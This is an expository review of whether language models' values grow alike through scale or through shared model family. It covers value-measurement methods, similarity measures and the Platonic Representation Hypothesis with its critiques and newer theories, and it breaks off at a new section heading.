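# Scale or Family: What Makes Language Models' Values Alike, and What the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Predicts

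## Model families, scale and what it means for two models to share values

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may have similar values more because they are similar in size than because they share a developer. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba offers Qwen2.5 in several sizes, including one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and one with 72 billion. Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta, has 70 billion. If size matters more, the larger Qwen's values should be closer to Llama's than to the smaller Qwen's, even though the two Qwens share a developer and much of their design and training.

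Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, use "values" to mean a stable pattern in a model's judgments across many contexts. This definition doesn't require the model to feel anything.

The answer matters to anyone who consults several models hoping for different opinions. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen models from ten families the same fifteen psychotherapy cases. On average, the panel's answers were as varied as 1.69 distinct readings of a case, compared with 1.43 for one model answering repeatedly. The study measured readings of cases rather than values, but the same concern applies to values. If size causes this sort of similarity, switching to another company's large model will not remove it.

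No published study seems to state the claim outright, so it is best to treat it as a hypothesis and attribute it to no one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Utility Engineering*. They found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models grow more capable, and wrote that this "holds across different model classes". But they did not compare this effect with the effect of family, which could still be stronger. Zhang and colleagues, who gave survey questions to 106 models, describe the values of the most capable ones as "stable across families" and those of small ones as scattered. Their figures are less clear-cut. Nine of the twelve models they list as closed-source are closest to the same one of five human value profiles, but six of those nine are OpenAI's GPT models. Only three of the other six closed-source models are closest to that profile.

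Some papers claim that family matters more than scale, but mostly for properties other than values. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) concludes that family, not scale, shapes which linguistic features a network's layers encode. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters arrange emotions internally in nearly the same way (correlation 0.919), and that each is closer to the other than to any comparable model outside the family. On values, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) finds models from one provider fairly consistent with each other despite differences in size.

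### Family, lineage and scale

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, for example by showing it good answers or by rewarding the better of two answers. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes the pretrained model as capable but "fundamentally incoherent", and post-training as the stage that makes it useful.

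Pretraining and post-training could each affect a model's values. Companies pretrain on overlapping text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap causes the similarity they found. Developers introduce their own preferences in post-training. When Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the values always changed, but the direction depended on the recipe. Qwen's values moved almost straight towards the human average, while early Llama's moved in a quite different direction. The claim about scale therefore partly assumes that what every large model gains from pretraining survives each company's post-training.

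A *family* is a set of models that one developer releases under one name. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) adds that members typically share features such as the pretraining method and differ in parameter count or in whether they have had post-training. The boundaries between families are unclear. For example, Vega-Barbas and colleagues count Google's Gemini and Gemma as one family but two "lines".

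*Lineage* is a broader term that covers everything a model inherits from others, including architecture, training data, training recipe, starting weights, and text or outputs that its developer copied from another model. Lineage can cross family names. Tulu 3.1 8B shares a name with neither Llama nor OLMo 2, but it started from Llama's weights and then went through post-training much like OLMo 2's, as the progress report *may research note* points out.

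Some models may share a lineage that isn't public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models give on multiple-choice exams. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer both failed on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Whatever the explanation, anyone who sorts models by company would count this pair as unrelated, and a few such pairs among the large models could be mistaken for an effect of scale.

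*Scale* means how large or capable a model is, and the usual measures can rank the same models differently. Llama 2 13B has more parameters than the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens (word fragments), compared with about 15 trillion for the newer model. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times parameters times tokens, which gives roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations for Llama 2 13B and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B also scores higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In the MMLU ordering that Mazeika and colleagues use, Llama 2 13B ranks below even Gemma 2 2B, which has about a fifth as many parameters.

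Parameter counts can also be ambiguous. Qwen-3-30B-A3B stores about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on any one token, so its size depends on whether one counts stored or active parameters. Many companies do not publish parameter counts for their commercial models, so benchmark scores are the only measure available for all models. But these scores also rise with newer data and better post-training, so when similarity between models rises with MMLU scores, size is only one possible cause.

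### How researchers measure a model's values

The simplest method is to ask. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from receiving a ceramic coffee mug to physicists discovering a new particle. They had each model choose between two at a time, and swapped the order of the options in case position swayed the choice. From the choices they computed a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks it. Their formula treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and gives the chance of picking x over y as

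P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x's mean is one unit above y's and both spreads are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. A fitting procedure adjusts the means and spreads until these predictions match the observed choices as well as they can. Each model ends up with a list of 500 numbers, and two such lists are easy to compare.

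Those answers have no consequences, though. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instead wrote scenarios in which a model must choose between two actions that serve different values. They follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who held that values show most clearly when challenged. They generated 11,188 scenarios from 66 values in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and had another language model grade how well each action served the value at stake. A model's score for a value is its average grade, between 0 and 1, across the scenarios that involve it.

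A third option is to use a questionnaire from psychology. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a standard set of 57 short portraits of people and what matters to them. The model rates how closely each person resembles it, from 1 (no resemblance) to 6 (strong resemblance). Each of 19 values has three portraits, and its score is the model's average rating for those three minus its average for the whole questionnaire. The subtraction corrects for the tendency of some respondents to agree with nearly everything. Because a model's answers vary between runs, Zhang and colleagues sent 150,000 survey queries to each of their models and recorded the full distribution of answers as well as the average.

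Researchers can also look inside the network at its activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes while it processes text. To get a *persona vector* for honesty, for example, a researcher collects honest and dishonest responses from the model, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the dishonest average from the honest one. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the result as a pattern of activity that controls the trait, since adding it to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the trait. A persona vector for honesty shows how the model encodes honesty, but not how highly honesty ranks among the model's priorities.

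Persona vectors from two models also can't be compared entry by entry, because they may have different numbers of entries and the tenth entry in one has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Researchers can instead compare the pattern of angles among the vectors inside each model.

### Two measures of similarity

Most of the comparisons use one of two formulas. *Cosine similarity* treats each list of numbers as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which equals the sum of the lists' entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. *Spearman correlation* compares only the order of the items in each list. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Both range from −1 (opposite direction or order) to 1 (same direction or order).

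Here are invented utilities for three models.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for a disease | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| A new park | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| A traffic jam | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| A flood | −2 | −4 | −2 |

A and B put the four outcomes in the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. Their cosine is 27 / (√10 × √110), or about 0.81, because B rates the cure far above the other outcomes. C reverses A's top two outcomes, which lowers their Spearman correlation to 0.8, but their cosine is 9 / 10, or 0.9. B is therefore closer to A by Spearman correlation, while C is closer by cosine.

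Cosine has another trap. Utilities have no natural zero: add 10 to every number in the table and no model's choices change, yet the cosine between A and B climbs from 0.81 to 0.93. The remedy is to subtract each list's own average first. (After that step, cosine similarity is the same thing as the ordinary Pearson correlation.)

### What "value correlation" can mean

Researchers use the phrase "share values" for different quantities that are easy to confuse. *Value agreement* is the correlation between two models' scores for the same outcomes or values, as in the table above, and it is high when the models favour the same things. The claim about scale is a claim about value agreement.

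*Value-structure similarity* is how far two models agree on which values go together. To measure it, researchers tabulate how closely each value is related to every other in each model, then correlate the two tables. Liu and colleagues did this using persona vectors for their 66 values in eight versions of Qwen and Olmo models, and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.84. That is high, but part of the similarity may come from the fine-tuning data, which versions fine-tuned with the same method shared.

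Two models can match perfectly on structure and disagree completely about what matters. Suppose the tables for four values look like this.

| Pair of values | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and fairness | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ambition and wealth | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Honesty and ambition | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fairness and ambition | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fairness and wealth | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Honesty and wealth | −0.4 | −0.5 |

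The six pairs come in the same order in both columns, so value-structure similarity is 1. Now suppose P ranks honesty first, then fairness, ambition and wealth, and Q ranks them in the reverse order. Their value agreement is −1. Similarly, a monk and a banker may agree that ambition and wealth belong together, and so one avoids both while the other pursues both. A value-structure similarity of 0.84 therefore does not show that Qwen and Olmo models would choose alike.

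The last quantity comes from psychology and involves only one population at a time. Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The evidence comes from correlations across people. Those who prize independence, for example, also tend to prize novelty and care less about conformity. Rozen and colleagues looked for the same circle in language models. To get a population, they ran each model 300 times on each of several prompts, asking all 57 questions in one session each time.

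With the bare questionnaire, the models either gave almost the same answers every time or gave inconsistent answers to questions about the same value. Rozen and colleagues concluded that a model under such a prompt is not like an individual with coherent priorities. They then told the model, on each run, to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as protecting nature. They placed the 19 values on a flat map, with correlated values close together, and aligned it with the map for 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. For Google's Gemini Pro, the total squared distance between the maps was 0.87 with the bare questionnaire, 0.71 when the prompt supplied only a person's name, and 0.11 when it supplied a value. Supplying a value brought the maps closer because anchoring a model on one value also raised its scores for neighbouring values on the circle and lowered its scores for opposite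 ones.

In this study, the values' order of importance was much easier to reproduce than their circular structure. Many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values roughly as people do, with correlations above 0.8, including some with prompts that reproduced the circular structure poorly.

None of this compares one model with another, so it is weak evidence for or against the claim about scale. Larger models also don't consistently match the human circle better. The larger Llama model came closer to it than the smaller one (0.10 against 0.18, with randomness turned off), but the smaller Gemma model came closer than the larger one (0.10 against 0.16). *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), which reports the circle in every model it covers, likewise finds that neither size nor benchmark performance consistently predicts a closer match to human correlations.

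### Two ways for scale to matter

"Scale makes models alike" could describe two patterns. A *size-level effect* means pairs of large models are more alike than pairs of small models. A *size-match effect* means models of similar size, large or small, are more alike than models of different sizes. These invented figures for value agreement show each effect alone.

| | Two small models | One small, one large | Two large models |
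|---|---|---|---|
| Size-level effect | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Size-match effect | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If family had no influence, either a size-level effect or a size-match effect would make the big Qwen more like the big Llama than like the small Qwen. Only the size-level effect fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that networks approach one shared statistical model of reality as they grow. If large models are approaching the same model of reality, they must also be becoming more like each other, but the hypothesis gives no reason to expect small models to be close to that shared model or to each other. A size-match effect would need another explanation, such as limitations that all small models share.

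A little algebra makes the claim exact. Write each model's list of values as a common target plus an error of its own. Let s² be the average squared error of a small model and l² that of a large one. If the errors are independent, the average squared distance between two models is the sum of their squared errors: 2s² for two small models, s² + l² for a mixed pair, and 2l² for two large ones. The mixed pair falls exactly halfway, so this is a pure size-level effect. But relatives probably share part of their error, through common data and recipes. If c is the covariance between their errors, the distance between a small and a large member of one family shrinks to s² + l² − 2c. The two large strangers are then closer than the two relatives when

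s² − l² > 2c

or in words, when growth removes more than twice as much error as the relatives share. With s² = 9, l² = 1 and c = 2, the relatives are at distance 6 and the strangers at 2, so scale wins. With s² = 4, l² = 2.25 and the same c, the relatives are at 2.25 and the strangers at 4.5, and family wins. Both outcomes are compatible with convergence, which is why evidence that large models converge cannot settle the question by itself.

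The "error" may also be noise. Small models contradict themselves more often. Mazeika and colleagues found that circular preferences (x over y, y over z, yet z over x) become rarer as models grow more capable, and fall below 1% in the largest. Inconsistent answers lower a model's correlation with other models, so an effect of size can appear even if the underlying values don't change with size.

The two effects can be told apart in real data, at least for mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 349 open models, the average was 42%. In their regression, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Each standard deviation of difference in parameter count subtracted about 2.2 points, which is a size-match effect. Parameter count itself hardly mattered, at about 0.1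 points per standard deviation for each model. Accuracy mattered more, with each standard deviation above the average adding about 1.4 points for each model, and another 2.3 if both models were one standard deviation above. Scale therefore had mostly a size-match effect when measured by parameters, but a size-level effect when measured by benchmark score.

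## What the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims and why

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". This hypothesis is the main theoretical reason to expect large models to resemble each other, whoever trained them.

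The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners who have only seen shadows on a wall take them for the real world. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the training data. Photographs of dogs depict the same animals that sentences about dogs describe, so a network trained only on photographs and a network trained only on text may represent the similarities among dogs, cats and cars in much the same way.

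### What converges, and towards what

A *representation*, in Huh and colleagues' definition, is a function f that turns each input into a list of numbers. They describe it by its *kernel*, the table of inner products between inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The inner product is cosine similarity without dividing by the arrows' lengths, so among arrows of equal length it is largest for those that point the same way. Two networks are aligned when their kernels are similar, meaning they put the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, even if their individual neurons don't correspond.

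Huh and colleagues propose that networks converge toward a representation of how likely events in the world are to occur together. They expect networks to approach it with scale, by which they mean more parameters, more data and a greater variety of tasks. Their argument covers only networks that must do well at many tasks, and only inputs that carry enough information about the same things. They don't say how large a network has to be to reach it.

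*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) separates five claims within the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: that representations share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. The claim about scale needs only the first two, which could be true even if the shared structure were wrong about the world.

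### Measuring alignment by nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues' main measure is *mutual nearest-neighbour alignment*. Pass the same n inputs through both networks. For each input, list the k other inputs closest to it in network A, and do the same in network B. Count the inputs that appear on both lists and divide by k. The score is the average of these fractions:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

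where S_A(i) is the list of input i's nearest neighbours in network A. The score runs from 0 (no neighbours in common) to 1 (all in common). To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the first a set of pictures and the second the captions of those pictures.

Here is an invented example with six captioned pictures and k = 2. For simplicity, each representation is an arrow on a flat page, described by a single angle. An item's nearest neighbours are the items with the closest angles.

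| Item | Vision model | Two nearest | Language model | Two nearest | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0° | wolf, cat | 200° | cat, wolf | 2/2 |
| Wolf | 10° | dog, cat | 240° | tulip, cat | 1/2 |
| Cat | 30° | wolf, dog | 210° | dog, wolf | 2/2 |
| Car | 100° | lorry, tulip | 330° | lorry, tulip | 2/2 |
| Lorry | 115° | car, tulip | 345° | car, tulip | 2/2 |
| Tulip | 160° | lorry, car | 265° | wolf, cat | 0/2 |

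The score is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. Two unrelated models would average 0.4, because each item has only five candidates for its two nearest neighbours. The angles are completely different in the two models, but that doesn't affect the score, and neither does the order of the neighbours. Long distances don't affect it either. The dog is 115° from the lorry in one model and 145° in the other, and the score would be the same if those figures matched.

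The example also shows that two models can agree on neighbours because a small collection offers few alternatives. The car and the lorry both count the tulip as a neighbour in both models only because no other item is closer. If the collection also included a bus and a van, the tulip would probably drop off all four lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the original experiments.

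A stricter measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares both kernels in full, including long distances. It resembles value-structure similarity, which also correlates two tables of relationships. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between things as different as an orange and Bill Gates may not be important.

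That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the criteria for alignment from weak to strong in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They point out that the hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, while its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weakest. Two networks may give each item the same neighbours and still differ in how they arrange everything further away.

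### The original experiments

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved, and measured alignment within each group on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. Models in the groups that solved more tasks were more alike than models in the groups that solved fewer.

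This resembles a size-level effect, with competence in place of size, but the models differed in more than competence. Forty-nine were small networks of one type (ResNet-18), trained on nearly as many different datasets, some of them synthetic images. Another 17 were vision transformers, ranging from tiny to giant. The strongest group probably consisted mostly of vision transformers, so some of its similarity may come from a shared architecture, and some of the weak models' diversity may come from their unusual training data.

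The second experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) counts eleven of them. The vision models were trained in five ways. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

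Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Alignment was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures together with text, and fell after further training on image classification. Language models that aligned better with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The scores were low, however. The highest was 0.16, so on average the best pair of models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. A score of 0.16 is still about sixteen times the chance level, which Koepke and colleagues put at about 0.0098. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

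Koepke and colleagues' measurements suggest a real difference. They compared neighbours in one vision model and one language model using increasingly large collections. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, though agreement held steady when they let k grow to 1% of the collection. The two models agreed on what broad kind of thing a picture shows, but not on which cars are most like a particular car.

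The experiment is also limited as evidence on scale versus family, because it shows language models growing more similar to vision models, not to each other. Even if both kinds of model are approaching one target, at a score of 0.16 two language models could still differ in many ways.

### Three proposed causes

Why would networks converge at all? Huh and colleagues suggest three causes, and each depends on a premise that other researchers have since examined.

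One argument for convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to networks that must perform more tasks. The premise is true almost by definition, since an extra task can only rule representations out. But the representations in a smaller set aren't necessarily more alike. There are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1, all within 1 of each other, while the equation x² = 100 has just two solutions, 10 and −10, which are 20 apart.

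*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested whether training on extra tasks brings networks' representations closer together. It used a miniature world of 5,075 real cities and seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities. The networks received code numbers for the cities instead of coordinates, so they had to work out the map from the answers. Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, while training on angles produced a flat sheet.

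Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one, even when they had no task in common, and their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. The single-task networks had also reached high accuracy, so good performance alone did not produce the similarity. This is good evidence for the first cause, but the conditions were favourable because all the networks had the same architecture and every task depended on one map. Tasks that don't depend on the same facts might not have this effect.

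The second proposed cause is capacity. Suppose one representation is the best possible. Small networks may be unable to compute it, and each will differ from it in a different way, while larger networks can get closer. This produces convergence only if networks that perform almost equally well have almost the same representation.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two networks can give nearly the same probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. The proof covers networks, including language models, in which the probability of an output y for an input x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) and g(y) are the lists of numbers that represent the input and the output. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, then under a mild condition their representations do match,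 apart from a linear transformation such as a rotation or a stretch.

For example, a network that sorts pictures into classes might place each class in its own cluster. A second network could have the same clusters in a different arrangement, with cats beside lorries instead of dogs, and each class's g moved along with its cluster. If we make every g longer in both networks, they become almost certain of the right class for every picture, so their probabilities become almost identical, but the arrangements stay as different as before. Nielsen and colleagues also found this in practice, when some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, performed about equally well with quite different representations.

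Language models may be less prone to this, because the construction relies on near-certain predictions and there are usually several plausible next words. In tests on synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks had more similar representations. Greater capacity may well make representations more alike, but good performance doesn't force networks into one representation, so something in how large networks learn must lead them to it.

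The third cause Huh and colleagues propose, which is meant to do that steering, is that deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly. There is a lot of evidence for the preference itself. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a recurring finding that common architectures and training methods are heavily skewed towards simple functions.

The evidence that the preference grows with size is weaker. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gave forecasting models a sequence that could continue in a simple or a complex way. In this single demonstration, the large version of one model family, Chronos, preferred the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller versions did.

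The simplest solution also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total length is the bits needed to describe a network's rule plus the bits needed to encode whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a finer rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The crude rule gives a shorter total up to 2,250 examples, and the finer rule gives a shorter total after that. In the paper's experiments, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this trade-off predicts. Two networks with the same bias toward simplicity can therefore learn different features if one has had much more data.

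### Alignment from other sources

Networks can also align without any of the three causes. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied deep linear networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix (a table of numbers). Many different sets of matrices give the same output, because multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix T can be canceled in the next layer with T⁻¹. Almost all of these equivalent networks are unaligned with each other.

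But stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, doesn't treat them equally. It behaves approximately as if it were minimising

average error + η × average squared gradient

where η is the size of each training step. Of all the networks with the lowest error, the extra term picks out a single representation (apart from rotation and scaling), and it is the same one whatever the network's width, depth or input format. Every layer of one network then aligns perfectly with every layer of the other. Neither tasks, capacity nor simplicity explains this, since all the candidate networks compute the same function.

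Ziyin and Chuang also list six ways to break the perfect alignment. One is weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small. Huh and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help networks converge by making them prefer simple solutions, but in this model it breaks the alignment. Another way is to change what the networks must output. Two networks can still align if they receive the same facts in different formats, but not if one of them has to produce transformed answers.

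Architecture can also make models' representations similar, even without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained versions, with random parameters, against 0.612 for the trained ones. Part of the 0.864 may be an artefact, since *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that such scores rise by chance as networks get larger. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat a high score between two transformers as evidence of something they learned about the world.

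### Pointwise mutual information

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of the endpoint. They imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one caption. A network learns about this world by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random.

Suppose rain makes up a quarter of all observations, and umbrellas another quarter. Random pairing would put rain and an umbrella together 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. Suppose that in this world they really occur together 1/8 of the time. If the network trains on equal numbers of real and random pairs, a pair of rain and umbrella is twice as likely to be real as random. The best the network can do is to give it log-odds of log 2, or 0.69. This quantity is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two events:

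PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

PMI is positive when two events occur together more often than chance, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they occur together less often than chance. If rain and sunglasses each appear in a quarter of observations but appear together in only 1/64 of them, their PMI is log(1/4), or −1.39.

The network in this argument computes its log-odds as the inner product of the two representations. A perfectly trained network therefore satisfies

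⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

with the same constant c for every pair. The inner product for rain and umbrellas must be 2.08 higher than the one for rain and sunglasses. Because every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, and so is every PMI. A network trained on pictures and another trained on captions end up with the same kernel, apart from the constant, though neither has any contact with the other's data.

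The result depends on unlimited data, perfect training and this kind of contrastive learner, but most language models learn by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive learners pick up similar statistics, and present PMI as only one candidate for the endpoint of convergence.

Not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products, so the argument also needs a technical condition. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that the PMI table qualifies if no two different events occur together more often than chance, a condition that pairs such as rain and umbrellas don't meet. The paper calls the condition somewhat strict and says that others can probably relax it.

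They tested the idea on real data, using colours. From a collection of small photographs, they counted how often pixels of different colours lie within four pixels of each other, computed the PMI for each pair of colours, and drew a map that placed high-PMI pairs close together. They drew similar maps from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. All the maps roughly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception. A PMI table records which things tend to occur together, not which are better, so its implications for values are a separate question.

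### Limits and counterexamples

The assumption that events and observations match one to one fails most obviously. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that words may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see what picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information shared by the inputs and the capacity of each model limit how closely two representations can align.

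They tested part of this by shortening detailed captions. Longer captions, which describe more of the picture, produced better alignment. When Koepke and colleagues dropped the one-to-one match and allowed several valid captions for a picture, as in most real data, agreement between nearest neighbours fell. The Wikipedia collection has only one caption for each picture, which makes convergence easier to find.

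Phillip Isola, the original paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that cases where models converge interest him more than cases where they don't, because science looks for what is universal. Focusing on those cases makes sense for finding a mechanism, but it is a poor way to estimate how strong convergence is in general, which a comparison with family requires.

Huh and colleagues also concede that robotics has not shown comparable convergence so far, and that specialised systems may never converge, since a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. Their most awkward concession concerns AI researchers, who tend to want systems that think like people and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Models might grow alike because their builders make the same choices, in which case the similarity would come from lineage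 rather than from the reality the models represent.

### Newer theories of why representations align

Theories published in 2026 try to explain the partial alignment that researchers observe. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that data have a hidden hierarchy. In language, the upper levels correspond roughly to meaning and the lower levels to vocabulary and local grammar. A sentence and its translation share only the upper levels.

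To test this, they invented languages in which each sentence starts as a single symbol that branches into two, then four, eight and finally sixteen. Two languages followed the same rules near the top and different rules near the bottom. The best way to predict the next word is to work upwards from the previous words to the hidden symbols, then back down. The shared symbols appear halfway through this calculation, so a network's representations of a sentence and its translation should be most alike in the middle layers.

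Small transformers trained on these languages showed that pattern, even when one network had learned only the first language and another only the second. The theory also explains why the similarity is imperfect, because the middle layers have to keep language-specific details that later layers use. It led to a new prediction that subtracting from each layer whatever can be predicted from the previous layer should remove much of this language-specific detail and make the representations of translations more alike. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in two real language models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B.

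They also distinguish similar neighbourhoods from shared coordinates, because two sets of representations can have the same shape even when a tool built for one fails on the other. In a network trained on both languages, they fitted a simple classifier to read a hidden symbol from sentences in the first language, then applied it to the second. The classifier worked there only if the network's training data included enough sentences that mixed the two. Without mixed sentences, extra data made the neighbourhoods more similar but did not make the classifier transfer.

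Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, start from objects and their attributes. They write a model's representation of an object X as

f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M) + noise

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones marking which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every model. M contains the weight a particular model gives each attribute, and A contains the direction in which that model encodes each attribute. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

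A dog and a cat share many attributes, such as being furry and being a pet, while a dog and a lorry share few. Another model may give "pet" more weight, which changes the distance between the dog and the cat, but they will probably still be neighbours. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when the noise is low and the directions in A barely overlap, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which objects are close together, while the larger arrangement can differ between models. This would explain why Huh and colleagues saw a clear trend when they measured nearest neighbours and hardly any when they used CKA.

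If the noise comes from having too few examples, models should agree most about common things. Bangachev and colleagues tested this with English words and found that language models and text-embedding models (which turn whole texts into lists of numbers) aligned better on frequent words than on rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does.

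In both theories, convergence depends heavily on training data. Doshi and colleagues' networks became more similar as the training data grew, even though the networks stayed the same size. Width also matters in Bangachev and colleagues' theory, because a longer list of numbers leaves more room to keep attributes separate. If these theories are right, parameter count explains only part of the difference between large and small models, and two equally large models could remain quite different on topics that were rare in one model's training data.

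### What a shared representation is about

Even perfect alignment would leave open what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in bad light. The state could mean "dog", in which case its response to the horse is a mistake, or it could mean "dog or badly lit horse", in which case there is no mistake. The correlation is the same either way, so it cannot settle which meaning is right.

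Alignment measures are built from correlations of this kind. They can show that two networks group inputs the same way, but networks that share an error would also align. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but does not establish that the models are converging on reality.

The usual reply appeals to function. Ruth Millikan and others argue that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The state means "dog" because it evolved to help with responding to dogs, so its response to the horse is an error. Networks have no evolutionary history, but Nicholas Shea's version of the theory allows learning to supply the function. Training could therefore give a network's states meaning. But to find out what a state means, researchers would have to trace how later parts of the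 network use it, which alignment scores don't measure.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations share a structure but deny that it captures fundamental reality. Their simplest counterexample is the dragon. The English and Portuguese words for it have nearly the same neighbours (serpents and monsters), and so do pictures of dragons, but no dragons exist to explain the match. Words such as "hot" are also a problem because the same lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a warm one. They add that many philosophers doubt whether "good" and "ought" describe anything in the world.

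Their own explanation is that people tend to mention together the things they experience together. On this account, patterns in the world cause patterns in text and photographs through human experience. This gives words in a language model some connection to things without appealing to Plato. It also means that the shared structure may be specific to human life on Earth. In that case, language models trained on human writing could still converge just as well, but on the world as people describe it, including fictional things such as dragons.

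## Whether representations still converge with scale once the measures are corrected

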